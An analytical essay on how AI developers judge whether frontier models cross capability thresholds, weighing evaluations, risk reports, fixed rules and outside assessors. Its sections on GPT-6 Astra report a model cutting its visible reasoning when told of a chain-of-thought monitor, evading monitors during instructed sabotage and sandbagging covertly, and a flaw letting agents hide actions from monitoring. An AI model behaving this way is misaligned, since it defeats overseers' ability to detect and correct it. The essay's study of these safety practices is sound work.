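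Anthropic did some of the work that crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required, without declaring that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Its policy required that once a model crossed the threshold, the company would identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, but did not adopt the other ASL-4 protections.

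Anthropic thus relied largely on the survey, rather than the saturated tests, to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, and the sabotage report made a mistake in that decision less dangerous. On the day it published the report, Anthropic corrected the card's description of its promise to write such reports, from "all future models" that exceed Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models" that do. Applying that promise also takes judgement, because people have to decide which models count as frontier and, once the tests are saturated, whether one model clearly exceeds another.

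thezvi thought it was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards, but that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. Five months later, he found the problem unsolved. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated, that Anthropic was relying on impressions, and that he saw no sign of a fix.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

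Anthropic had changed its thresholds by the time it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. CB-1 now covers help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Anthropic reached the second conclusion largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the company's biology evaluations. Anthropic had decided that certain weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. The company says these weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce human expertise.

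This argument can be made even when a test is saturated, because an expert may see that a model can't carry a project through even if it gets nearly every question right. But the card's executive summary doesn't name the weaknesses or explain what happened to any beyond the "several" that remained. If Opus 5.5 overcame some of them, a reader would want to know how much weight those had been given.

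Weaknesses also matter less if a user could work around them. For the earlier Opus 5, thezvi reports that Anthropic pointed to the model's unproductive checking of its own work and its poor sense of how large a task should be, which led it to over-engineer. Neither is a gap in biological knowledge. An experienced scientist might correct both by telling the model to stop checking and keep the plan simple, and CB-2 concerns teams that could well include such a scientist.

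Comparing each model with the last one can also hide gradual progress. Suppose a company considers a 5-point difference modest, and each new model scores 4 points higher than the one before. After five releases the score has risen 20 points, although no single comparison looked worrying. Anthropic's attention to particular weaknesses gives some protection against this, but a full new assessment every few releases would give more.

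Full assessments are slow, however. MCNAIR, which published an independent review of the CB-2 finding on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knows, the company's newest automated test for CB-2 was a task on designing RNA sequences, introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Anthropic released several more capable models between then and Opus 5.5.

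The wording of the threshold may have mattered as much as any test. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database that tracks companies' published policies, the old threshold focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance.

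In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a model fits the old wording better than the new one, because it can help a capable team a great deal without replacing the world's best specialists. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion under the old wording, but that would have been harder to justify.

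Despite the finding, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 more than the minimum safeguards for CB-1. It released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, whereas thezvi's account indicates that Opus 5 did not have Fable's stricter classifiers. A company can therefore strengthen safeguards in response to growing capability or doubt without declaring that a model has crossed the next threshold.

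### AI research and alignment risk in the same card

Anthropic also changed its test for AI research. Opus 4.6 had come close to matching an entry-level researcher. Seven months later, Anthropic described the much stronger Opus 5.5 as far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. Both statements can be true because the second doesn't single out entry-level staff, but a reader who saw only the conclusions might think the risk had fallen.

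The other part of the finding is that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. In April, Anthropic had clarified that its threshold refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and not in researchers' productivity. The distinction matters a great deal. Suppose half the time on a project goes to researchers' work and half to waiting for experiments. If a model makes the researchers twice as fast, the project takes this share of the original time:

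0.5 / 2 + 0.5 = 0.75

If researchers' work accounts for half the time it takes to improve a model, and AI doubles their speed, progress is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33 times, as fast. Even if their work took no time, progress would only double. Employees in a survey can judge how much a model speeds up their own work, but not how much faster the company's models improve, so Anthropic needs measures of the whole process. It reports that external test results were consistent with its conclusion. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators.

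The evidence on alignment was mixed. Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", which is higher than the "very low" it gave Opus 5 in July.

Anthropic changed its published conclusion with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, saying it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents were outside the planned measurements, and a record score on the audit did not reverse the change they had prompted. This seems right, because the audit consists of simulations and the incidents showed behaviour that earlier assessments had failed to predict.

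Anthropic refers to its August Risk Report, which it wrote before releasing Opus 5.5, for the details. The report gives four grounds for believing that no severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, and Anthropic rates the strength of each. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while the experiments with deliberately bad training and the review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic argues that the four together make it "very unlikely".

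The combined strength of four moderate arguments depends on how independent they are. Suppose the initial probability of misalignment is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If all four would fail for the same reason, such as a model that hides its aims well, they count as one, and the probability falls only to about 11%. Anthropic's fallback is that catastrophic harm would be prevented even if such misalignment exists, but it considers this only "somewhat likely".

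Anthropic relied on safeguards outside the model to make up for another poor result. In agentic tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. In response, Anthropic temporarily set its classifiers to block possible jailbreaks more readily, which also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

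### Astra from doubt to designation

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra took less than a month. After a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day without giving any scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training.

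Doubt was enough to trigger these controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, as reasons for the wider slowdown. After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It also held back a large training run until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

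A perfect benchmark score proved to be weak evidence. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in exploiting each. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI suspected contamination. It reported that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but still received full credit, because it recalled a different flaw from a later year and used that one to run its own code.

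OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On another new test, which uses software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against 1. Nearly all of the flaws involved were also previously unknown.

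The evidence that best matched the threshold came from tests in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. The threshold requires the model to work without human help, so OpenAI allowed the experts only to supervise for safety and check the results, not to suggest ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends as experts normally would. Astra had web access, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

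Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. An automated grader would probably have counted the first attack as a success, which would have overstated the result. On the operating system, Astra took no more than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

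Irregular's results were harder to reconcile with the threshold. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's tests on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. In doing so, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, succeeding in 59% of attempts on average. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and both versions of the threshold concern hardened targets.

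OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation of the conflicting evidence, which is reasonable because a working attack is stronger evidence than another team's failure on different targets. The published evidence still doesn't meet the threshold if read literally, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels". OpenAI had shown complete attacks on one browser and one operating system, and it had to judge that these, with the other results, were representative of many. It sensibly withholds the products' names and configurations because some systems may still be vulnerable, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how well protected the targets were.

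### Why OpenAI thought the safeguards were enough

After the designation, OpenAI had to show that it could release Astra safely. In OpenAI's test on a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The test measured only the model's own refusals, and the product has further filters. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

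The evidence about misaligned behaviour was mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. But Astra had become harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught every attack. When the instructions also mentioned that monitor, without telling Astra to hide anything, the model wrote much less reasoning, in some cases none, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks.

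The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had two abilities that could help a model evade monitoring. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same success rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about the content of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, up from 48%. The institute ran out of time to test the model as an agent, and it made no claim about whether Astra actually evades monitors.

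OpenAI nonetheless made monitoring one of its main protections against misaligned actions, a choice the results only partly support. A monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on the planted target, so the decline mattered most for monitors that read only the reasoning. But in some other tests, where OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage, the model evaded even the monitor that saw both.

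The case for release therefore relied heavily on evidence that Astra seldom tries to misbehave. Transformer questions this evidence because the model is very aware of being evaluated and might behave well to pass. OpenAI addressed the problem more directly on 9 September, six days after it published the card, when it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The addition did not change the finding, but it made the account more cautious than the one readers had at launch.

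### Low scores and refusals in Astra's biology tests

OpenAI weighed the evidence for biology quite differently in the same card. It used four automated tests to assess whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which concerns help for experts developing novel threats. The table gives the better result where OpenAI reports results for both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
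|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations arise in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not given |

Astra's scores crossed none of the thresholds, which was enough for OpenAI to conclude that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It set the thresholds for the new tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so even this apparently mechanical decision depended partly on opinion. The company does not say whether it set the thresholds before it saw Astra's scores.

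SecureBio's test results were less clear-cut. Astra reproduced published biological AI models to 83% of their reported performance, up from 69% for Sol, and was one of the first models SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the limits of the task. It also got SecureBio's highest scores to date on two sets of virology questions, about 58% on each. It scored about the same as Sol on two other tests and worse on a third. These results show progress on long tasks that OpenAI's four prediction tests might miss, but they don't show that Astra had reached Critical.

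A low score can be misleading, as one retired test shows. The model had to identify which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Astra scored 0.0%. Picking one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, so Astra probably failed because it chose none or several. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions had worked out the number of binding proteins from a label left in the test's software.

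OpenAI's own work on sandbagging raises the more serious doubt. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

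This affects the biology finding much more than the cyber one, because a model can pretend not to know how a protein behaves but can't fake a working attack on a browser. OpenAI found no attempt to hide the sandbagging except when it asked for one, so the low biology scores probably reflect the model's real ability, though they are weaker evidence than they would have been for Sol.

At the lower biology threshold, High, doubt worked in the other direction. Astra passed three of four indicative thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while noting that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change the conclusion. On one of the three tests, it passed only because of how OpenAI handled refusals. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, or 63.3%, which is below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then used what it calls probes to find the questions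 the model had declined or only partly answered, and counted those 16 as correct:

(38 + 16) / 60 = 90%

SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, also over the threshold. Either adjustment changes the test result, but the overall finding would probably have been the same without one, because OpenAI had also treated earlier models as High.

OpenAI also found Astra below High for AI self-improvement. In the main published comparison, the model resolved 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's research, below the indicative threshold. OpenAI could therefore still use a test score to support placing a model below a capability threshold, which Anthropic could no longer do for Opus 4.6.

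### An alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google separates an early alert from a finding that a model is dangerous. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses four areas: cybersecurity, machine-learning research, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

ConductAtlas records that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, and that safeguards remained active. The model was more capable in this area than its predecessor. Google could therefore report an alert together with a finding that the model had not reached the critical level, whereas OpenAI's announcement in August led to pauses before the company had decided whether Astra was Critical.

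This gives outsiders earlier notice than a simple yes or no, but not much idea of how close the model is to the critical level. If the alert were at 68 and the critical level at 80, a score of 69 and a score of 79 would lead to the same announcement.

### Where doubt led to safeguards

Companies did not always apply the precautionary rule. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 but not to Opus 4.6, although by then its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the AI-research threshold. One possible reason is that precaution was harder to take for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had spent months preparing the ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them, while thezvi considered the company badly unprepared for ASL-4. In the formula for precaution, the company needs a higher *p* before it acts when *C* is higher. A company could openly justify requiring a higher *p*, but a problem arises if being unprepared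 makes people more willing to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

Expert testing changed a conclusion most clearly in Astra's case, where the conclusion was at first uncertain and the testing helped lead to a designation. Readings of a model's activations do not appear to have decided any finding.

| Decision | Conclusion | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | Treated as over ASL-3 | Failure to rule the threshold out |
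| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Below AI R&D-4 | Staff survey and other judgements, with a sabotage report as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 5.5, novel weapons | Below CB-2 | Similarity to Mythos 5.1, including several of its weaknesses |
| Claude Opus 5.5, misalignment | Low risk, not very low | Incidents during earlier cyber evaluations |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, August | Critical not ruled out | Early evaluations and expert assessments |
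| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, September | Critical | Working attacks under expert supervision, supported by new benchmarks |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | Treated as High | Three of four tests over the threshold, one only after adjusting for refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | Below Critical | Low scores on four automated tests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cybersecurity | Alert reached, critical level not | Google's judgement that the model remained below the critical level |

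## Whether the evidence should carry fixed weights

Anthropic relied largely on a staff survey to place Claude Opus 4.6 below one threshold, and OpenAI relied on four automated tests to place GPT-6 Astra below another. Neither company had published a rule for how much such results should count. A company could write one in advance, for example by giving benchmarks and expert testing 40% of the weight each and red-teaming 20%, and treating any model with a total above 50 out of 100 as dangerous.

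That rule would work badly. Suppose a model gets a danger score of 30 on the benchmarks and 30 from the experts, but the red team gets it to break into a hardened system, which earns the full 100:

0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44

The company would clear a model that had just demonstrated the ability in question.

The right weight depends on the result as well as the method. In the hypothetical screening test described earlier, a low score changed the company's estimate a lot and a high score hardly changed it, so no single percentage weight for benchmarks would suit both results. The more serious disagreement is about whether companies should state in advance which results will lead to which actions, or decide after seeing all the evidence.

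### The case for judgement

OpenAI defends relying on overall judgement in its framework, and Anthropic moved in the same direction when it replaced its rule-out tests with Risk Reports. The main argument for this approach is that tests go out of date. If a company had given Cybench a heavy fixed weight in 2024, the test would still have carried that weight in 2026, after Opus 4.6 had saturated it. The company could revise the weights, but each revision would lose some of the benefit of fixing them beforehand.

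Tests also vary in quality. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. A model that works for hours with tools can do things that such a test would not reveal. Reviewers who know how a test was run can discount the result if the test was poor, whereas a formula with fixed weights would count it as much as the result of a good test.

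A third argument is that a formula gives companies a reason to train to the score. If a model needs new safeguards once it scores 80% on a virology test, a developer can train it to forget the facts on that test and leave the rest of its virology knowledge intact. A developer can also end up with a passing score without intending to cheat. Suppose its candidate versions vary independently around an average score of 82%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each version has about a 25% chance of scoring below 80%. If the developer tests 12 versions, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will pass as safe. Anthropic's practice of reporting the highest score from any snapshot prevents this kind of selection.

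Keeping the questions secret also helps. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, although it could still choose between versions of a model if it learned how each one scored.

The risk of gaming is also a weaker argument for judgement than it seems, because a company can game its own judgement. If nobody has written down what would count as a worrying result, a company that wants to release a model can find a reason to discount almost any result.

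### The case for stated rules

The fullest argument for explicit commitments comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or tell later whether it did what it promised. A company that never states how much risk it will accept still sets a level through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily see that level or notice when it changes.

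xAI's framework is a good example. The company's draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had a good reason to drop them, and the written numbers clearly didn't prevent the release. But they did let outsiders see that something had changed, which would have been much harder if xAI had promised only to use its judgement.

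Commercial pressure is the other main reason for wanting rules. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested the allegation. But pressure can affect decisions even in a company with good intentions, because a delay has an immediate and certain cost, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. This gives a panel weighing mixed evidence a reason to find the reassuring results more convincing.

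Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against each other could all weaken their standards.

Gupta and colleagues favour rules because, they argue, even a controlled trial is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify beforehand what result would matter. In their study, they defined a non-expert separately for each type of weapon. For biology, it was someone who had passed at least one college course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. They also specified which steps of an attack the plans had to cover, and required scenarios that aimed at 100 or more casualties. Researchers who made these choices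 later could pick the definition that gave the more convenient answer.

Defenders of judgement can reply that a precise number may be no better founded than an opinion. OpenAI based some of its thresholds for Astra's biology tests partly on a survey of experts, and writing a threshold to three decimal places doesn't make it more accurate. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but they object that it limits what outsiders can check before something goes wrong.

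But much of what they and others ask for doesn't require certainty about the science. In the frontierrisk review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI complains that Google DeepMind doesn't explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. A company can answer those questions even if its tests are unreliable. The reviewer also finds one of the new capability levels notably vague. It covers models whose stealth and awareness of their situation might significantly undermine human control, and Google DeepMind doesn't specify which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

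### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria to find out how much the companies commit to. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could get 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed all the scores, and the team published its reasons for each of the 780 grades.

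The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The table gives the five highest totals. The last column is an extra calculation that averages the three groups other than governance.

| Framework | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance | Total | Without governance |
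|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% |

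The study uses fixed weights, and its ranking depends on them. If governance is left out, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic and G42 drops from third place to fifth. Reasonable people could weight governance differently, but because the weights are published, anyone who disagrees can change them and see how the ranking changes. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to check G42's high position.

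The last row combines the best grade that any company received on each criterion. At 54%, it is three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Its lowest figure is for analysing risks, the group of criteria that includes thresholds. No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm by the number of victims and dollars of damage, but gives no probability. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

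The researchers graded only what each company had promised in its framework, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company is careless. A company might do more than it promises, or less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite its commitment to share evaluation results. The researchers also gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold that was far too high to catch anything. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the results don't cover the policy's rewrite around Risk Reports.

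Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to act at a score of 80% takes on a risk that it would avoid by promising to act "as appropriate", so the law could lead companies to promise less.

### Between a formula and a free hand

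Stelling and colleagues propose that each company state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The company would then pair each capability level with a required level of protection and use a threat model to show that each pairing keeps the risk within that limit.

Here is how that might work, with invented numbers. A company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty biological attack. It estimates that 20 groups a year will try to use the model for one, that the safeguards will stop 99% of them, and that the model gives each group that gets through an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The risk is roughly:

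20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

This is twice the limit, so the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of the groups. The company could turn that into a target for its red team. By the earlier formula, the red team would need to make about 600 independent attempts without a success to show that fewer than 0.5% of attempts succeed.

Two of the inputs are little better than guesses, and a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the answer. The calculation is still better than an unexplained judgement in one respect, because a critic can identify which number is wrong and work out how much it matters. Anthropic's August Risk Report instead states its conclusions about misalignment in words such as "very unlikely", which readers might convert into quite different probabilities.

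A more modest approach leaves the weighing to the company but requires it to describe each test fully. This is the purpose of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, STREAM's developers found that no model report satisfied the standard's criteria. Outsiders who want to apply their own weights therefore often lack the details to do so. Full reporting would supply those details, but it would not explain why the company trusted one result more than another.

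A company could also fix its response to an alarm and leave the final conclusion open. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between preliminary screening signals and confirmed findings of risk. A rule based on that distinction could require extra safeguards immediately after any alarm, and let the company remove them only after a slower study showed that the alarm was false. Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

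### Three tests with a shared blind spot

Acting on any single alarm sounds very safe, but how safe it is depends on whether the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose a company uses three tests, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the share of dangerous models that all three miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from one cause that defeats all three tests at once. That cause affects 10% of dangerous models. For each test to miss 20% in total, it must also miss one in nine of the remaining 90% for reasons of its own. The share that all three miss is then:

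0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

Each test is as good as before, but the three together miss more than twelve times as many dangerous models. Adding a fourth test with the same weakness would leave the miss rate at about 10%. If the tests were independent, a fourth would cut it from 0.8% to 0.16%.

Clean results from several tests are much weaker evidence of safety when a shared cause can make them all miss the same dangerous model. Suppose the company starts with a 30% estimate that its model is dangerous, and that each of three tests clears 90% of harmless models, independently of the others. If all three clear the model, the estimate falls to about 0.5% if their misses are independent, but only to about 5.6% with the shared cause.

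The choice of rule depends on the overlap too. With the same assumptions, the company could require safeguards after one alarm, two or three:

| Safeguards required after | Dangerous models missed, independent tests | Dangerous models missed, shared cause | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two alarms | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% |
| All three alarms | 48.8% | 36.8% | 0.1% |

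If the tests are independent, acting on any one alarm catches far more dangerous models than waiting for two. If a shared cause affects their results, it catches only slightly more, and it still flags nearly ten times as many harmless models. That may be acceptable if the safeguards impose little burden or are temporary. A company also shouldn't treat every alarm alike. If a red team has produced a working attack, the company has no reason to wait for a benchmark result to confirm the danger.

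Shared causes of error are easy to find. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, and this awareness could affect several tests at once. Poor elicitation can also affect several tests if every team uses the same inadequate tools. A mistaken threat model can too, since the experts, question writers and red team may all be looking for the wrong kind of attack.

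A company could estimate the overlap by running all its tests on models that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour, like those in AuditBench, and counting how often different tests miss the same behaviour. It could also add evidence with a different weakness, such as training records, which would still cover how a model learned to behave well in tests. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model will be insufficient to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. It wants third parties to examine the training as well, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

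### What independent assessors could add

OpenAI has argued that outside assessments protect against blind spots. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

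That review also shows how little can reach the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed. A year earlier, OpenAI had described similar discretion, telling the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promises not to interfere with such findings.

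On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each will examine a different part of its work:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which employees they can interview |
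| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI must approve members of some of the research teams and can set different terms for each assessor. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that nobody outside the company can read its internal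 Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The terms improve on the summer review in one respect. thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right and will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people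 with authority over the company will see the results on internal-only models, but the public won't.

Employees' statements are harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's safety panel dismissed a bad test result without a good reason. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not know what it was.

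These projects mostly check whether the evidence is sound. They would do less to show whether OpenAI weighed it properly, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest plan is a second Transluce assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, which is meant to include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions.

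Anthropic's commitment to outside review of its Risk Reports comes closer to addressing the question of weights, because a reviewer can start from the company's conclusion and check whether the evidence supports it. MCNAIR did this for the finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. But frontierrisk notes that Anthropic will seek these reviews only under certain conditions, so they may not cover every report.

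Outside assessors can share the company's blind spots, especially if they use its models, tools and test records. They may also have to rely on AI. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An assessor may also reach no verdict. Apollo reports in *Scheming research* that it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A company that wants outside opinions to count should decide beforehand what it will do if an assessor gives none.

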